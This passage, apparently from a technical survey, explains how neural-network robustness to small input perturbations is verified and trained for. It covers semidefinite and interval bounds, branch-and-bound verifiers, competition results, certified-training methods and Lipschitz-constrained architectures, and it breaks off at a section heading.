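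Raghunathan and colleagues tested the bound on an adversarially trained MNIST network with three hidden layers. At a budget of 0.1, PGD attacks caused 9% error, and the semidefinite bound guaranteed that no attack could push the error above 18%. The linear bound certified nothing, partly because both methods used interval limits for the hidden layers. On a network from their earlier work, the new bound cut the certified error from 35% to 20%. The earlier certificate bounded the gradient over all inputs and worked only for networks with one hidden layer.

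The bound is slow to compute, taking about 25 minutes per image even for these small networks. It is also weaker for deeper networks. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) proved for a least-squares version of the attack problem that the bound is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, but usually not for several layers.

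### Complete verification by branch and bound

If a bound fails to certify an input, a complete verifier can split the problem into cases. Suppose the budget in the example rises to 0.7. The true worst margin is now 0.1, but the linear bound is −0.043. The verifier can split on the sign of x1 − x2, the input of the second unit:

- If x1 − x2 is at least zero, h2 equals x1 − x2 exactly, and the linear programme gives a lowest margin of 0.1.
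- If x1 − x2 is at most zero, h2 is zero and the margin is at least 1.5.

Both cases are safe, so the input is safe. Splitting on the first unit would not have helped, because the looseness in the bound comes from the second unit. The bound would still be −0.043 in the case where x1 + x2 is positive. Much of the effort in verification therefore goes into choosing which neuron to split.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure. It computes a bound for each case and discards the cases with positive bounds. It searches each remaining case for a misclassified point and splits the case again if it finds none. Once a case fixes the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear there and the linear programme is exact, so the search must end. But the number of cases can reach 2^k for k unstable neurons, which is more than a billion for k = 30. If the network has only a few inputs, a verifier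 can split the input box instead.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases the search has to visit. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes CROWN-type bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor and includes the sign conditions in the backward pass. It can also add cutting planes, linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

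A method that quickly decided robustness for every ReLU network could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can encode the formula:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
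- Each clause becomes one unit. For the clause above it is ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C), which equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- Each variable also gets two units, combined as ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1). This is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The margin is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative and is zero only where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The margin therefore stays above zero over the whole box exactly when no truth values satisfy the formula. The box is an ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation set, centred on the point where every input is 0.5, with a budget of 0.5.

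This makes the problem at least as hard as 3-SAT. It is also in the class NP, because a linear programme can quickly check whether an adversarial example exists once the sign of each neuron's input is given. Strictly, "NP-complete" describes the question of whether an adversarial example exists, which no known algorithm answers quickly in every case.

Particular cases can still be easy. Ladner and colleagues report results on 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in a similar way. Four verifiers solved all of them.

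### What current verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the broadest view of what verifiers can do. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones, and α,β-CROWN won (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

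In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again, against 12 other tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. These totals are weak evidence about large networks, because almost a third of the tasks use classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The results by benchmark are more informative, and the table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six benchmarks.

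| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
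| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017, verifying one property of the collision-avoidance networks could take days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task.

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values, but Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. A small enough change leaves few neurons unstable in a network of any size, so this result does not show that verifiers can certify VGG-16 at the usual budgets. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller,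 but α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 tasks unsolved at a budget of only 1/255. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a strong attack could break, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These counts include answers that lacked a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs.

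Branching appears to account for much of the winner's lead. SuperSimple, an entry that combines an attack with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds but never splits a problem, produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching because the designers of several benchmarks left out tasks that CROWN alone could solve.

Verification is still a bottleneck for networks trained to be certified. For one 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six such networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 images unresolved, about 5%. The rate was only 1.3% for the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, but two networks at 2/255 had much higher rates:

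| CIFAR-10 network, budget 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network's certified accuracy may be lower only because some of its images are unresolved. If all the unresolved images turned out to be safe, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the standard network.

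## Training a network so that it can be verified

A verifier can prove little about a network trained only for accuracy, because the bounds on the network's scores are usually far too wide. Certified training adds a bound to the training loss, so that training favours weights that keep the bounds tight. The main methods differ in how they compute the bound and how heavily they weight it relative to the loss on clean or attacked images.

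### Why ordinary networks have wide bounds

Interval bounds widen from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. A ReLU narrows them, by half on average in an untrained network. Even at a factor of 10, seven such layers with ReLUs between them would widen the intervals by a factor of about 156,000. A change of 2/255 in each input value would then leave every class score uncertain by more than 1,000 in either direction, too wide a range to determine which class scores highest.

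Adversarial training does not solve this problem. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a complete verifier on adversarially trained networks for up to ten minutes per image on the first 500 test images. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 it certified 17.4%, so verification can sometimes succeed on such networks when the perturbation is small.

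A loss computed from bounds grows with the width of the intervals at the output. Training can lower it by raising the margin or by narrowing the intervals. It can narrow them by shrinking weights that add width without helping to separate the classes, or by pushing neurons' inputs away from zero so that the neurons become stable, meaning that each stays on or stays off throughout the perturbation set. A neuron that stays off passes on no width. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, Mao and colleagues estimated that a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many unstable neurons as an adversarially trained one.

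### Training on interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made interval bounds practical for training. Their method, usually called IBP like the bound itself, passes the image through the network normally and also propagates intervals for the whole perturbation set. It then builds a set of worst-case scores, with the true class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The training loss is

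κ · L(clean scores, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores, y),

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. With κ = 0 the network trains only on the bound, and with κ = 1 it trains only on clean images.

Training on the full budget from the start tends to fail. The first bounds are so wide that they give almost no information about the right class, and the network can lower the loss by making all its scores nearly equal. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowered κ to 1/2 and raised ε to the full budget. This let the network adapt while the bounds were still informative. They also found that training for a larger budget than the one used in testing could improve robustness on new images.

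With this schedule, training with the loosest of the common bounds worked better than training with more elaborate ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reduced the best published certified error from 78.22% to 67.96%, and on MNIST at 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%. This was partly because the loosest bound is quick to compute, which allowed larger networks and more tuning. Looser bounds can also give a loss that is easier to optimise.

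### Tighter bounds and smaller boxes

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden neurons but computes the final margin with one backward pass of CROWN's linear bounds. This gives a tighter bound than intervals alone but takes moderately more computation. In the paper's experiments, plain IBP with κ = 0 did not converge stably on all models when ε rose quickly. A second weight, β, allows CROWN-IBP to start with the linear bound and shift gradually to plain intervals.

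SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, keeps the interval bound but applies it to a much smaller region. For each training image it takes three steps:

- PGD searches the perturbation set for the point with the highest loss.
- The method places a box of radius λε around that point, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the box inwards if part of it lies outside the perturbation set.
- Interval propagation bounds the loss over this small box, and the network trains on the result.

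SABR becomes IBP at λ = 1, where the box fills the whole perturbation set, and approaches adversarial training as λ approaches zero. Shrinking the box reduces the looseness of the bounds more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues proved that if the inputs to a ReLU layer are more often negative than positive, as they observed in trained networks, the average output width grows faster than in proportion to the input width.

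MTL-IBP, from the 2023 paper on expressive losses, does not shrink the box. It mixes two losses:

α · L(worst-case scores, y) + (1 − α) · L(scores at the attacked point, y).

The second term uses an attacked image, whereas IBP uses a clean one. De Palma calls a loss expressive if changing a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss, which is a lower bound on the adversarial loss, to the interval bound, which is an upper bound. SABR and MTL-IBP are both expressive, so a researcher can choose how strongly to train for verifiability.

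For the network with two inputs and a budget of 0.6, suppose SABR's attack finds the worst case at (1, −0.6). With λ = 0.1, the box has a radius of 0.06 and its centre moves to (1, −0.54). Intervals then give a lower bound on the margin of 0.18 for this box, compared with −0.7 for the full set.

| Training loss | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.201 |
| Attack loss, if the attack finds the worst case | 0.554 |
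| IBP, κ = 0 | 1.103 |
| IBP, κ = 1/2 | 0.652 |
| CROWN-IBP, κ = 0 | 0.598 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.607 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.609 |

The true adversarial loss is 0.554. SABR and MTL-IBP come about as close to it as CROWN-IBP, although they use only interval bounds and an adversarial attack.

### Valid certificates from an invalid bound

SABR and MTL-IBP do not guarantee an upper bound on the adversarial loss. If the attack in the example had stayed at the unaltered input, where the loss is 0.201, SABR would have given 0.250 and MTL-IBP 0.291, both well below 0.554. IBP also lacks this guarantee whenever κ is above zero, because the clean loss can make the mixture lower than the true maximum.

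The choice of training loss does not affect whether a certificate is valid. A sound verifier takes the trained weights as fixed and bounds the margin over the entire perturbation set, so its proof does not depend on how those weights were found. A poor training loss can, however, reduce the number of images that can be certified.

However, the training loss no longer measures how much the network can certify, and bounds that take little compute often fail on the finished network. In experiments by Kaulen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, complete verification took an average of 52 seconds per image for networks trained with SABR and 7 seconds for networks trained with IBP.

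### A separate radius for each image

All these methods train with the same target radius for every image, even though some images lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. Requiring the full radius for every image can make the network less accurate on images it could never certify at that radius. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) instead trains on each image at the largest radius that interval bounds can currently certify, up to a fixed cap.

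The bounded margin falls steadily as the radius grows, so a standard root-finding routine can find the radius where it reaches zero. In the two-input example, this radius is 0.375. The method then updates the weights to raise the bounded margin at that radius, which also enlarges the certified radius. An image that the network misclassifies has a radius of zero and contributes only its ordinary loss. Two rounds of root-finding per update are accurate enough, but a training step still takes about 3.3 times as long as one in IBP.

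On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8.8/255, the method reached 62.21% clean accuracy with an average certified radius of 41.80% of the cap. IBP with κ = 0 had a similar average radius, 41.23%, but its clean accuracy was 13 points lower, at 48.94%. Nurlanov and colleagues also tuned κ for IBP, and at κ = 0.8 it reached 62.84% and 40.70%, so a better choice of κ could provide most of the method's gain at this point on the curve.

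The case for adaptive radii is stronger at higher clean accuracy. With clean accuracy held at 75%, the average radius was 18% of the cap, compared with 9% for IBP. On Tiny ImageNet at 38% clean accuracy, the figures were 14% and 7%. These radii come from interval bounds alone, so they do not show how the two methods would compare under complete verification. The larger comparisons of certified training described below do not include adaptive radii.

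### Retraining the methods under equal conditions

Papers on certified training usually take their results for competing methods from earlier papers, which may have used weaker verifiers or less tuning. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retrained the methods using the same seven-layer convolutional network and training schedule, and evaluated them with the same verifier. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales neuron values using statistics from a group of images. They tuned each method by grid search for the highest certified accuracy.

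Nearly every method improved after retraining, and the older ones often caught up with the newer ones. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the published certified errors were 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best newer method. After retraining, they were 6.20% and 6.05%. At small budgets, the newer methods still did clearly better. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 64.41% of the test images, compared with 55.99% for IBP.

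The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3. All six networks certified the same 9,180 images and failed to certify the same 452. If their failures had been independent, all six would almost never have failed on the same image. Some images therefore seem to be hard for this whole family of methods, which limits what a small change to the loss can achieve.

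### Searching the whole trade-off curve

CTBENCH reports one network per method and benchmark. This can mislead, because each method can produce many networks, some with higher clean accuracy and others with higher certified accuracy. Tuning only for certified accuracy may select a network that loses several points of clean accuracy to gain a tenth of a point of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods by their trade-off curves. A network is on a method's curve if no other network found for that method is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

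Kaulen and colleagues searched for these curves with Bayesian optimisation. After training each network, the search updates a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy from the training settings, then tries the settings predicted to extend the curve most. The settings included the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of the schedule, the training budget and each method's weights. They ran three searches of 100 networks for each method on each benchmark, so every method had 300 networks per benchmark.

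During the search they estimated certified accuracy with fast bounds. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks along the resulting curve, skipping near-duplicates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 227 hours and the verification about 1,590 hours, each on one data-centre graphics processor.

The table sets one network from each curve beside the CTBENCH result. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

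| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
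| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 |

SABR changed the most on Tiny ImageNet, where it gained ten points of clean accuracy and almost eight points of certified accuracy. In CTBENCH it trailed MTL-IBP by nearly seven points of certified accuracy, but after the search the gap was 1.6 points and SABR had the higher clean accuracy. Most of the earlier difference therefore came from the methods' settings. The two studies used different verifiers, which may explain some of the smaller differences in certified accuracy.

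No method is best in every setting. At the two smaller budgets, SABR generally has the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rises from 60.03% to 64.49% along SABR's curve, while clean accuracy falls from 83.10% to 79.90%.

Later work on IBP had often fixed κ, the weight on the clean loss, at zero, but the search gave final values of about 0.18 to 0.89 for the IBP networks listed from the CIFAR-10 curves. At each budget, the network with the highest clean accuracy also had the highest final κ. As in the original MTL-IBP networks, the weight on the bound, α, was much smaller at 2/255 (0.001 to 0.002) than at 8/255 (about 0.2 to 0.5).

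### Little progress at large budgets

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined trade-off curve, with IBP and CROWN-IBP at the end where clean accuracy is highest. The search found a highest certified accuracy of 35.74%, for an MTL-IBP network with 51.87% clean accuracy. The best IBP network had 35.35% certified accuracy and 50.98% clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% in 2018, so eight years of work on this family of methods added less than four points. The gap between the two methods was wider at 2/255, where the best certified accuracy was 64.61% for MTL-IBP and 55.99% for IBP, and the MTL-IBP network was also ten points more accurate on clean images.

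Results plateau similarly on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, where IBP reaches 98.52% standard and 94.00% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches 98.66% and 93.73%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled and that future research should focus on them.

The search may have missed slightly better networks at 8/255. It capped both α and λ at 0.5, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy were at or near that cap (α = 0.488 for MTL-IBP and λ = 0.5 for SABR). Mao and colleagues had found a SABR network with a certified accuracy of 35.34%, higher than any on the new SABR curve. These differences are too small to change the conclusion about stalled progress.

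The figures in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is common in the field. They consider earlier published results inflated for the same reason. Part of the drop they measured with held-out images may instead come from having fewer training images, since a fifth were set aside. The figures also depend partly on chance, because the search trained each network only once. When they retrained networks with the selected settings and new random seeds, some settings fell behind others on the curve.

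### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover accuracy by having the certified network (the student) learn from an adversarially trained one (the teacher), which has higher clean accuracy but is almost impossible to verify. Both methods use the same architecture for teacher and student and keep an interval bound in the student's loss.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features, the values just before the last layer. It adds this goal to CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but mixes the margins instead of the losses. De Palma trained six networks with the teacher and six without, which isolates the teacher's effect fairly well. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one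 percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was within statistical error.

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, has the student match the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x′) + α · L(worst-case scores, y),

where x is the clean image, x′ is the image after an attack on the student, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. The student has to answer on the attacked image as the teacher does on the clean one.

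The teacher's probabilities also limit how confident the student should become. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the student's ideal difference between the two scores is log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such target, and its loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with the interval bound, but they did not test this explanation separately.

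On MNIST, AD-CERT reached 99.25% standard accuracy and 98.53% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.1, and 98.85% and 93.98% at 0.3. The next table compares it on the harder benchmarks with CC-Dist, whose results are averaged over six runs, and with the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues found without a teacher.

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | CC-Dist | MTL-IBP after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
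| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 39.80 / 30.45 |

Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on all these benchmarks, but they compare against the CTBENCH figures for older methods. Against the more thoroughly tuned MTL-IBP networks, AD-CERT leads by only about half a point on CIFAR-10 and trails by more than two points on Tiny ImageNet. Using a teacher and searching better for settings thus bring gains of similar size, and combining them might do better than either alone.

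The two teacher methods are hard to rank. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and with settings chosen for AD-CERT, CC-Dist certified 59.80% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and AD-CERT certified 65.20%. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43%, so most of this gap probably comes from the teacher and the settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

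Neither teacher raises certified accuracy at 8/255 much above 35%, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this budget. Results from SortNet, a different kind of network designed to limit how fast its scores can change, support this suspicion. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%, which is more than four points above the certified accuracy of any of the ReLU networks.

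## Certificates from networks with limited sensitivity

When a network's design limits how fast its scores can change, as SortNet's does, computing the scores once is enough to certify an image. The margin gives a certified radius, so there is no need to run a search or bound individual neurons. SortNet certifies against ℓ∞ changes, but most networks of this kind target ℓ2 changes.

### A radius from the margin

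A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v,

where the bars stand for ℓ2 length. With L = 1, moving the input by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1. Any number above the smallest valid L also satisfies the definition, so an overestimate still gives valid proofs but smaller radii.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned this inequality into a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance ε, which lowers the true class's score by a and raises another class's score by b. The scores together move by at most Lε, so a² + b² is at most (Lε)². The margin falls by a + b, which is largest when a and b both equal Lε/√2. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 · L · ε, and the prediction cannot change within

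radius = margin / (√2 × L).

With L = 1, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 0.71. The usual test radius of 36/255, about 0.14, needs a margin of about 0.20, and a radius of 1 needs a margin of 1.41. Multiplying every score by ten does not increase the certified radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. Most designers fix L at 1 and train the network to produce large margins.

If a two-class network outputs its margin as a single number, the certified radius is the margin divided by the margin's Lipschitz constant, without the factor of √2. In the two-input example used for the other bounds, the margin at (1, 0) is 1.5 and can change at most twice as fast as the input, so the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75. No larger radius is possible because the margin is zero at (1, −0.75).

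### Multiplying the layers' constants

The factor of two in the example comes from multiplying the layers' constants. The first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which lengthens every vector by a factor of √2. The ReLUs never increase the distance between two points, and the final subtraction can increase it by another factor of √2.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general rule that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant. The constant of a linear or convolutional layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Finding the network's exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025). Semidefinite programmes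 give tighter bounds than the product but require a lot of computation for large networks.

The product can be far too large because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

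Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on the small MNIST network that Wong and Kolter used. After ordinary training, the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while an attack found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97. When they trained the same network to have large margins relative to the product bound, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

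A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network with 56 layers has a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

Orthogonal weight matrices make the product bound useful. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A chain of such matrices also preserves length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, equal to the product of the individual constants.

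The activation function also affects the certificate. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps every negative number to zero, which shrinks margins without lowering the bound on the network's sensitivity. Many certified networks instead use MinMax, which puts the larger number in each pair first and so leaves the vector's length unchanged.

### Three ways to control the constant

A training step that only follows the gradient of the loss will usually make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Researchers have dealt with this by adding a penalty to the loss, computing the weights from unconstrained parameters, or changing the optimiser.

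Parseval networks (2017) add a penalty proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I, which pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality. Training trades this penalty off against the classification loss, so each layer's Lipschitz constant ends up only near 1. GloRo (2021) leaves the weights unconstrained and includes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants in the training loss. The certified radius is then computed by dividing the margin by the product of the trained network's constants.

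Penalties need less memory than exact orthogonality, but the certificate depends on computing the Lipschitz constants correctly. The usual method, power iteration, repeatedly applies a layer and its transpose to a vector and approaches the spectral norm from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping too early gives a constant that is too small, and therefore a certified radius that is too large.

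Parameterisation builds the constraint into the layer. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and its exponential is a rotation by that angle. Training can change θ freely, and the weights stay orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a different formula:

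W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This formula reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. It avoids the iterative approximations in two earlier layers, SOC and LOT, whose errors could break the constraint. Convolutions need an extra step, because making each kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal. However, parameterisation requires computing the formula and its gradient at every training step.

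Manifold optimisation starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes it only by rotations. It removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, converts the rest into a small rotation and multiplies the current weights by it. The network therefore needs no formula to make its weights orthogonal. However, Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, so this approach needs an architecture built from ordinary matrices.

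The choice of layer seems to affect the computing resources needed more than it affects accuracy. Lai and colleagues trained the same basic architecture with seven kinds of layer on CIFAR-10 and additional generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Their own orthogonal layer scored highest, but a version that used a penalty reached 78.1%. LOT scored lowest, and it needed so much memory that the network had room for only two LOT layers instead of twelve. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, provides many of these layers through a common interface to make such comparisons easier.

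### Residual connections and attention

Modern image networks rely on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the standard bound on the constant of the sum is 1 + K. This bound is often loose. For example, if g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5, but the block halves its input, so its constant is 0.5.

In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by making g a single convolution with no activation. The whole block is then linear, so power iteration can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly. Their network, LiResNet, applies the activation after each block. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18. A conventional residual network stayed near 60% at every depth, and a plain convolutional network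 fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12 and failed to train with 18.

Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no global Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each element of a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so how fast they change depends on the size of the tokens.

No single constant limits how fast the output of dot-product self-attention can change with its input. For example, suppose the input is the three numbers 0, c and −c, and each number's attention weights come from a softmax over its products with all three. For the first number these products are all zero, so its output is the plain average, which is 0. If the first number increases slightly, weight moves from −c to c, and the output rises at a rate of (2c² + 1)/3. This rate is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c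 = 100, and it grows without limit as c increases.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, but Luo and colleagues report that the known bounds grow with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. Researchers have designed substitutes whose constant is finite over all inputs, but none that Hu, Zou and colleagues tried came close to LiResNet in certified accuracy. Hu, Zou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to loose bounds on the substitutes.

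### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, so the training loss has to enlarge them. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · L · ε to the score of every wrong class before computing the cross-entropy. For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, this is 0.20. If the true class scores 0.5 and another class 0.4, the network classifies the input correctly, but the loss is computed with the other class at 0.6, so training continues to widen the gap between them.

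Scores in these networks vary over a narrow range, so ordinary cross-entropy is a poor training loss. With two classes, a margin of 0.20 is enough to certify the image but corresponds to a probability of only 55%. Many methods therefore divide the scores by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the same margin corresponds to 88%, and the loss puts more weight on images that the network still gets wrong. At a higher temperature, training keeps increasing margins that are already large, which improves certification at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

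GloRo adds an extra output class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any class other than the predicted one could reach, relative to the predicted class, if the input changed by at most ε. The network certifies an image when the predicted class scores higher than this extra class, so ordinary classification training also trains the network to certify its predictions.

This loss mainly penalizes the closest wrong class. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that early in training, this class changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images on Tiny ImageNet, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their loss, EMMA, raises the scores of all wrong classes at once. The increase for each class corresponds to the radius already certified against it, capped at ε, and is zero if that class currently scores higher than the true one. Compared with an earlier GloRo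 loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

Lai and colleagues reduce the loss on images that already have large margins, so that training concentrates on the others. On ImageNet, this change alone raised LiResNet's clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%.

### LipNeXt

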